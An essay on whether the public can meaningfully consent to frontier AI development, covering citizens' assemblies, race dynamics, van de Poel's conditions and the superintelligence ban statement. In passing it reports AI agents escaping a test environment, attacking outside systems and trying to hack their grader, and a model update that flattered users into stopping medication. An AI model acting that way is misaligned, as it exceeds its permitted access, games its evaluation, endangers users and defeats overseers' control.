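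Landemore admits that the first stage would reach an unrepresentative part of humanity. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly a billion monthly users. Even if nobody used more than one, that would be about three billion of the world's more than eight billion people, and hardly any of them would be in China, where these services are not available. She replies that the men who wrote most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations built on those constitutions and corrected them. This is a fair defence of an imperfect start, but it works less well for a decision that nobody can reverse. Women could win the vote later because those states still existed and could change their laws.

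An AI model summarising what a billion people had said might also skew the summary towards its own views without anyone noticing. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading AI models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey.

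The companies would also own the platforms and the models that did the summarising, and they have more at stake in the answers than anyone else. Austin complains that a few executives already make these choices without political accountability, and cites Altman's view that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits. Landemore proposes recorded debates between several models, and would ask the United Nations to convene the final assembly. She concedes that a few companies would still control all the models.

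In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a 2025 series of essays, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam study earlier online consultations in the United States and Singapore. They warn that such platforms can attract many participants but give them no influence unless an institution has committed to using the results. Collecting a billion answers through a chatbot would not remove the need for that commitment, and a company could cite the number of participants as a sign of public approval.

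### AI agents that speak for people

Some researchers want AI to do more than ask questions and summarise. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that interviews a person and then argues for her views in a discussion with other people's agents. This would let her take part in far more decisions than she has time for, including some that depend on information a company can't make public.

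The team, most of them at Google DeepMind, first tested the idea with invented people in 5,947 discussions about how to divide a budget for AI safety. Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later also did better. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude pulled the result towards their clients' wishes more than those running on four other companies' models, and agents running on Mistral's model did so least. Under such a system, a citizen's influence would depend partly on which product she used and how well she instructed it, so someone who had never used AI would be at a disadvantage in a debate about it.

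The researchers then brought in 746 real people. Most preferred to join the discussion themselves, but they preferred having an agent to giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone. They rated agents nearly as fair as taking part directly. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify what people say, not to replace it.

Replacing the people would be much worse. In an earlier trial, the team ran 1,000 discussions in which agents spoke for invented people and wrote rules for groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the invented people were so easily satisfied. Real people disagree much more. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop until safety checks were possible, and 5 percent wanted them to go faster.

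In the same 2025 essay series, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise simulations that stand in for citizens' participation. A further reason to agree with them is that a simulated public can at best show what people might accept, which is hypothetical consent, and whoever builds the simulation chooses the assumptions. Real citizens can also surprise the organisers by refusing to discuss the question put to them.

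AI can help without taking a citizen's place. The workshop report *'Supercooperation'* describes an assembly on climate policy in Seoul, where 50 residents chosen by lot deliberated. Other citizens sent in comments online, and AI sorted these to show the assembly which views many people shared. Habermolt, a system built in Singapore, does send an agent to argue for each user, but the user can read what it said and correct it at any time. If she reads the record, this is closer to instructing a lawyer than to being simulated.

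### An assembly as a witness

Landemore has also proposed that the public help decide the speed of AI development. None of the companies' exercises proposed this. She wrote *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, after the heads of several AI companies said in September 2026 that the industry should slow down. They argue that the companies can't slow down on their own, because each fears that its rivals will continue, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other.

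They compare this with a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter would rather share the stag, so one who trusted the others would stay.

Suppose five companies are in this position. Slowing down is worth 4 to each company if all five do it, but nothing to a company that slows down while another races ahead. Racing is worth 3 whatever the others do. A company therefore gains by slowing down only if it thinks the chance that all four rivals will too is above 75 percent. If it thinks each rival is 90 percent likely to slow down, independently of the others, that chance is about 66 percent, so it will race. If it thinks each is 95 percent likely, the chance is about 81 percent, so it will slow down even if nobody punishes companies that race.

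Landemore and Tang think this trust requires verification and "a witness that is credible to all parties". Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access to their systems, which would provide some verification. But the companies engage the evaluators and define the risk levels to check for, so a rival company or government has little reason to rely on the evaluators' reports. Landemore and Tang want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

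All of this depends on whether the race is a stag hunt. If a company that raced alone would gain 6 instead of 3, racing would be its best choice whatever its rivals did, and no witness could change that. President Trump seems to see the race this way. Hendrix reports that in September he rejected calls for a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. The two sides therefore disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and experts cannot agree on that either.

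An assembly would also struggle to act as a witness in the literal sense, because its members could not inspect a model themselves and would have to rely on specialists. They might still help by choosing the evaluators and deciding what to check, since neither a Chinese nor an American company could then say that its rival had picked the evaluators. But members would need protection from their own governments, and someone would have to pay for the assembly without controlling it.

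### Which questions to give an assembly

Because lay members depend on specialists for facts, some supporters of assemblies would give these bodies only part of the job of governing AI. An assembly would decide in advance what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and later judge whether companies and officials had kept to those decisions. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate did something like the first task when it turned a national emissions target into policies its members considered fair.

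These supporters would leave it to officials to find out why an AI system had failed, because that work needs specialised knowledge and has to be quick, and the details might help an attacker. Officials would also handle emergencies, within limits that an assembly had set earlier. When AI agents broke out of their confinement at OpenAI in 2026, a panel of citizens could not have traced how they did it, but it could have decided a year earlier which tests were too dangerous to run on internet-connected computers, and asked later whether the company had obeyed.

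Deep uncertainty makes the first of these tasks harder. An assembly can't usefully declare that it accepts a 1 percent risk of disaster if one expert puts the risk at 0.1 percent and another at 20 percent. It would do better to set conditions that don't depend on a probability, such as who may stop a test, what a company must publish and what evidence it must produce before going further. The Halifax jurors and the east Londoners asked for much the same conditions on nanoparticles.

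Citizens' Track on AI, which campaigns to give community assemblies and global deliberation a formal place in international AI governance, published recommendations in July 2026 for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations process. Landemore thinks that assemblies in Ireland and France have already shown that the method works, and that governments now have to give assemblies official standing, fund them and commit to acting on the results.

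## Whether AI development could meet the conditions for consent

Ethicists have already proposed conditions for risky technology that do not depend on knowing the probability of harm. Van de Poel abandoned informed consent as the test for experimental technology and proposed sixteen conditions instead, only one of which is approval by a democratically legitimate body.

Van de Poel began with three codes for research on human beings: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association wrote for doctors, and the Common Rule, which covers research in the United States. He traced nearly every duty in them to four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly. He then asked which duties still made sense outside a clinic. For example, all three codes require a study's benefits to justify its risks. People cannot weigh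 effects they cannot list, so van de Poel asked only whether they could reasonably expect some social benefit.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at any given time, meets few of the conditions in full:

| Group | Conditions | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Containment and gradual scaling | Developers first use safer ways of learning, contain risks as far as reasonably possible, scale up in steps, and do not weaken society's ability to recover from surprises | Partly met for testing; unmet for containment and scaling; resilience is in dispute |
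| Power to stop | Someone monitors the risks, someone can and will change or stop the experiment, society avoids becoming locked in, and everyone knows who is responsible for what | Partly met |
| Informed subjects | The people exposed know about the experiment | Partly met |
| Democratic approval | A democratically legitimate body approves the experiment | Partly met in the European Union, unmet in the United States |
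| Influence | The people exposed can affect how the experiment starts, runs and ends | Unmet |
| Withdrawal | They can leave | Met for some users, unmet for everyone else |
| Benefit and fairness | People can reasonably expect social benefits, vulnerable people are protected, left out or gain more than others, and hazards and benefits fall fairly | Met for expected benefits, unmet for the rest |
| Reversal or compensation | Developers can undo the harm or, failing that, compensate for it | Partly met for models that companies run themselves, unmet for published weights |

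Van de Poel regards the conditions as duties that bind developers unless a stronger moral reason overrides them, and he warns against using them as a checklist. An AI company could fail to meet several of them and still be justified, but it would have to give the public that stronger reason.

### Containment and gradual growth

AI companies test their models before release, but in 2026 the tests themselves did damage. That summer, a group of AI agents at OpenAI left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei adds that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

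Van de Poel requires containment only as far as is reasonably possible, so a single escape doesn't prove carelessness. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times investigation, which reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the escape. If that is right, the company could reasonably have done more.

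The condition about scaling up in steps comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who preferred small reforms that people could learn from to sweeping ones. AI companies could fairly say that they already work this way to some extent, since each model is somewhat better than the last and users soon find its faults. But people need time to learn from one step before the next. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab could align and monitor its systems well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

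AI models are hardest to contain once their weights are published. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so it could not take back the copies even if it later decided that the model was too dangerous.

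### Who can stop it

Companies sometimes stop their own work. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the agents escaped, and Anthropic has delayed training its latest model. But van de Poel wants it to be clear in advance who is responsible for stopping an experiment, and a pause that a company can end whenever it likes gives the public little assurance.

Outside evaluators now have more access. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with four evaluators, each with a defined scope, and kept the right to redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

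Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The evaluators have similar access but less power, because a bank supervisor reports to an authority that can punish the bank. METR can tell the public that a model is dangerous, but it then depends on the company or a government to act.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had left their test environments, according to Reuters.

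Some lawyers think the law's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, European officials can keep a finished model off the market but can't stop a company from running dangerous tests on it beforehand. This gap would include incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which agents carried out while they were being tested.

### Information, approval and influence

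The public has had plenty of general warnings about AI. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The evidence behind such warnings is harder to get. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves the people exposed to the danger unable to judge how large it is.

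Europe's elected parliament passed the AI Act, so Europeans have approved rules for AI through a democratically legitimate body, even if they have not approved the development of any particular system. The American arrangement is much weaker. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding" and compared to a constitution. The one-page document calls for checks at four levels, including evaluators from outside the company and a board independent of its managers. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

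Trump is an elected president, so the accord has some connection with voters. But Congress did not vote on it, and it imposes only a moral obligation, which no court can enforce. Companies promised to supervise themselves, which is different from a public body approving what they do. Amodei signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start".

Companies' own rule-making has the same defect, however fair its procedures are. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. A good review board can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech. Similarly, an AI company that wrote an excellent constitution for its model would still have written it without any authority from the people it affects.

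Van de Poel also wants the people exposed to the experiment to have influence over it as it runs. The companies' consultations did not give them that influence, because hardly any decisions depended on their answers.

### Who gains and who pays

It is reasonable to expect social benefits from AI, and even its critics mostly agree. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Even if that is far too optimistic, the benefits could be large.

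On fairness, van de Poel requires that vulnerable people be kept out of the experiment, get extra protection, or gain more from it than others do. A translator who has lost her clients to AI has had none of these, unless her government provides good unemployment support. Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Its shareholders face the same risk of dying in a catastrophe as everyone else, but they are paid for taking it.

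Compensation is possible for some harms. For example, a hospital can sue the supplier of a faulty AI tool. But compensation is impossible when nobody can trace the harm to a particular model or when nobody would be left to pay. Van de Poel's conditions about stopping and containment therefore matter most for harms that can't be compensated.

### What withdrawing would mean

People would have to be able to withdraw their consent to AI, as patients can, especially since they would have given it when they knew least. How much withdrawing consent can achieve depends on who does it.

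A person who chose a chatbot for herself can withdraw by closing her account. Withdrawal works less well when somebody else chose the system. A patient whose doctor uses AI to write up appointments can ask the doctor to turn it off, but only if she knows it is on. A loan applicant can go to a different bank, but if several banks use the same software, she may still be subject to it.

A town can refuse a data centre before construction starts, as Monterey Park did. Once the data centre is running, the town would have to close it and perhaps compensate its owner. Closing it would end the noise and water use there, but the models would move to computers elsewhere.

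A country can do more, because its government could order companies to stop offering a model. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company could cut off access there within hours. A hosted model is like the sterile mosquitoes in Burkina Faso, which officials could remove with insecticide. Published weights are more like a gene drive, because people who have downloaded them can go on copying and changing them after the government withdraws its permission. A country's refusal also could not protect it from cyberattacks launched elsewhere.

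Everyone could withdraw from AI development only if governments acted together. Governments could stop the training of new systems, because it requires large data centres that are hard to hide, but they could not delete every copy of the old ones. If people lost control of a superintelligent system, withdrawal might be impossible in practice. Consenting to build one would therefore be more like consenting to an amputation than to a course of tablets, which a patient can stop taking, and it would need much more care beforehand.

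Rapid AI development makes it harder for the public to withdraw consent. If a company releases a new model every three months and a legislature needs eighteen months to pass a law, the company will have released six more models by the time the law passes. A government could reduce this problem by giving permission that expires. For instance, it could require companies to obtain a new licence every two years to train systems above a certain size. Development would then stop unless somebody made a successful case for continuing, so the public would not have to organise a campaign to stop it.

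### Reporting harm after release

People also need a way to find out that something has gone wrong. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose systems that would let anyone affected by an AI product report a bad experience. An administrator would combine the reports, look for patterns and take an action planned in advance for that kind of result.

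They illustrate the need for this with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025. Users complained online that the updated model encouraged people to stop taking their medication and agreed with conspiracy theories. OpenAI had not spotted the problem in its own tests. It reversed the update about a week later.

That was a real correction, and it happened because the fault was widespread and easy to joke about. Many faults are neither. Suppose a million patients use an AI tool that schedules their medicines, and without it about 50 of them would suffer a serious dosing mistake each month. If the tool raises that number to 90, no patient or doctor will notice, since each sees at most one or two cases. An administrator who collects all the reports and knows the usual figure could see the difference within months. American health agencies already use reports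 this way to look for vaccine side effects.

Dai and colleagues know of no such system for AI in mainstream use. Several databases collect news stories about AI incidents, but they cover misuse of many products and can't show how any one product usually behaves.

A reporting system would meet van de Poel's condition on monitoring and would give people some influence. It would amount to withdrawal only if enough reports forced somebody to act, which depends largely on who runs the system. A company running its own system could promise to reverse an update once reports pass a certain level, but it would also set that level. A health regulator could order a product off the market without the company's agreement.

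Even a well-run reporting system would miss many harms. A junior lawyer who can't find work, for example, doesn't know which model, if any, is responsible. Reports also come after the harm, which is acceptable when a chatbot flatters its users but doesn't help prevent a catastrophe.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

Some people want the public to agree before anyone builds a system that could cause irreversible harm. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that on 22 October 2025, scientists and public figures published a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology. The signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

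The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until most scientists agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project had "strong public buy-in". The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". At one point the site showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

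The order in which the two conditions are met matters for consent. If scientists first agreed that superintelligence was controllable, voters would no longer be agreeing to a danger nobody had listed, and much of the information problem would disappear. But scientists may be unable to agree until somebody has built something close to it. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who opposes the statement, doubted that existing research could continue under an "until proven safe" rule.

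Van de Poel's approach of learning from small steps suggests that researchers could study systems well below superintelligence and use what they learn to decide whether to go further. Amodei, who opposes a ban, says that current models are already "an almost endless gold mine" for such study. But it is unclear how much researchers can learn from weaker systems about one that outperforms everybody, and those who disagree about that will also disagree about when the first condition has been met.

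The signatories themselves disagree about how much the second condition adds. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, called the proposal "simply" one for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Bengio wanted the public to have a much stronger say. The difference would matter if scientists one day agreed that superintelligence was safe and most people still did not want it. This is likely enough, since many respondents to the 2026 polls said they would not want to live in a world run by such systems even if the systems worked as intended. Someone who would go ahead anyway treats public agreement as desirable but not required.

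### Who would judge buy-in

The statement does not specify how much support counts as strong, which public must give it, or who decides whether it has been given. Geneticists left the same questions open when they asked for "broad societal consensus" on germline editing, and nobody ever answered them.

In a national American poll that the Future of Life Institute published with the statement, 64 percent thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. The poll doesn't establish the claim by Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that 95 percent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. Some people who dislike unregulated development may still want to win a regulated race, and others may have no opinion. Neither the institute nor a company that sells AI should be the judge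 of public buy-in.

Talk of "buy-in" adds to the problem, because people in business often use the term for winning support for a plan they have already made. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, remembers hearing there that the company had to "sell the public on AGI" so that people would not get angry and stop it. His recollection appears in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement. If a company spent a billion dollars on advertising and support rose from 30 to 60 percent, a pollster would record strong buy-in, but the public's consent would depend on whether the advertisements were true.

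Abiri's work helps narrow the choice of judge. He argues that rules for AI should come from bodies that a society already treats as entitled to make them, that officials should explain the rules in terms local people find credible, and that people should be able to challenge decisions before an impartial reviewer. In most democracies this points to a legislature or a referendum, perhaps after a citizens' assembly has heard the evidence. But he defines legitimacy as the public's belief that power is exercised rightfully, and people can be talked into a belief. A judge of buy-in would therefore have to consider how people came to agree as well as how many did.

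No national body could decide for other countries. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, and a superintelligent system built in the United States would affect the rest. Governments would probably need a treaty under which none of them could lift the ban alone.

Ball objected that such a ban would need a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, which might be worse than the danger. Tegmark replied that campaigners rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered, fairly, that child labour is much easier to police. Another participant pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without a central world power. The Biological Weapons Convention supports both sides, because it created no world government but also has no inspections to catch cheats.

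### Rivals who will not wait

The most common reason for not asking the public is that a refusal would be pointless. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which notes that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if nobody defected.

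A government can change the incentives for companies in its own country. Suppose slowing down is worth 4 to each company if all do it and nothing to a company whose rivals race, while racing is worth 3 if others race and 6 if they don't. Each company then does better by racing, whatever the others do. If the law took more than 3 from any company that raced, each would always do better by slowing down, so companies that could not safely slow down alone could all do so.

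This does not work for a company in another country. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates that on 3 December the best model with published weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese companies did not, the Chinese companies would probably take the lead. Amodei therefore wants democratic countries to coordinate first and to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones where possible, with ways to check that they comply.

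Even if refusing AI development would only hand the technology to somebody worse, it would not follow that the public had consented to it. A town may be wise to accept a chemical plant and insist on filters if the company would otherwise build it just upstream, but its agreement would not be voluntary. That risk can justify a government's decision to continue developing AI, as an emergency can justify treating a patient who has not agreed, but the government would have to defend its decision without claiming public consent.

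### What delay costs

Delaying AI development also does harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that doctors could not have treated his own early cancer fifty years ago. The people who would die during a pause have not consented to it, just as the rest of the public has not consented to the risks of going ahead.

A rough calculation shows that the dispute depends on how many deaths superintelligent AI would prevent and how much a delay would lower the chance of catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year. If AI prevented all of those deaths from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would mean about 60 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill more than 8 billion people. The delay would therefore save lives on average if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more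 than about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, the threshold falls to about 0.075 percentage points.

These thresholds are low, so anyone who takes the danger seriously has a reason to favour delay. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk. But experts disagree about the probabilities, and someone who puts the danger at one in a million will see delay only as a loss. Delay could even increase the danger if it let a careless rival go first. The average also leaves out conflicts between people, since a woman with six months to live has a good reason to vote against a pause that benefits everyone younger.

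Some supporters of the ban on superintelligence think patients need not lose much. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, says that many people want powerful AI tools for science and medicine but don't want smarter-than-human systems designed to replace people. Patients would lose little from a ban if narrower tools can find the cures, but a great deal if only a general system could, and nobody knows which is true.

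### Refusal out of fear

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology had ever met the statement's two conditions, and listed the printing press, cars and mobile phones among those that caused a panic. The worry is reasonable because people tend to overrate new and vivid dangers, and a majority that refused AI out of fear would deny its benefits to a minority that wanted them.

However, fear is a poor reason to ignore a refusal when the people who know the technology best share that fear. The complaints about the printing press came from scribes rather than printers, but the warnings about AI come from the companies' own leaders and staff. A voter who fears losing control of superintelligence has therefore not misunderstood the developers. Mowshowitz also reads the ban as covering only systems that might plausibly be superintelligent, which would leave nearly every product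 now in use unaffected.

Voters could also later reverse a mistaken refusal, unlike a mistaken decision to build something uncontrollable, though millions of people might die because of the delay.

### A public that can only say yes

At present companies go ahead unless someone stops them, so development continues if the public does nothing. Under the statement's proposal, a ban would stay in place if the public did nothing. The default a society starts with may matter more than how it words the eventual question.

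Even under a ban, organisers could keep repeating the question until they got a yes that could not be reversed. Suppose a government holds a vote every year on whether to allow superintelligence, and each vote has a 20 percent chance of a yes, independently of the others. Over ten years, the chance of at least one yes is about 89 percent. Since building the system can't be undone, a yes in one unusual year could override nine refusals. Requiring a yes in two successive votes would lower that chance to about 27 percent. It would also give people who had agreed a year to reconsider, which is the closest such a decision could come to being revocable.

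Consent also requires that a vote against the system can have an effect. If a government promises a referendum but lets companies train the system, buy the computers and hire the staff in the years before it, voters will be asked to destroy an existing system. Many would hesitate to do that even if they would never have chosen to build it. The vote would therefore have to come before the investment, or at least before the last stage of it.

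### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 the developers began to say publicly that they were moving too fast. Dario Amodei published his essay on 12 September, a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk, who founded xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing development.

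Amodei proposed that every leading company admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said that pacing does not mean halting. He also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation.

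In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggesting a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, measures to pace the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build ever better successors without people in control. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

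Lovely thinks all this leaves the public out, because nothing Amodei has said about democracy lets people decide whether anyone should build the technology. Amodei's promise to stop doesn't let them decide either, since it depends on what the company believes and not on whether the public refuses.

Lovely also points to the timing. When asked on CBS in September whether he would give up the technology to the government, Amodei said that he feared its abuse by a single government as much as by a single company. He preferred some kind of joint governance by several elected governments, which he said would take years. In a February podcast, he had said that legislatures were too slow to help write Claude's constitution today. Yet he has written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If it does, and joint governance takes years, elected governments will get their share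 of control after the most important decisions have been made.

The criticism is a little unfair to the November essay. A law that limited the pace of AI would need a vote in Congress, and legislators who can slow development can also halt it. Amodei's proposal would therefore involve an elected body with the power to refuse, though he hopes it won't use that power. It would not involve anyone outside the United States, and it remains a proposal.

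Lovely asked Amodei whether any public would choose to allow recursive self-improvement if it could decide through a citizens' assembly or a referendum on the scale of Brexit. They may disagree less than it seems, because Amodei also wants the law to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He says that a partial version has already begun across the industry. A vote on that version would therefore come late, but the public could still vote on the full version before anyone has built it.
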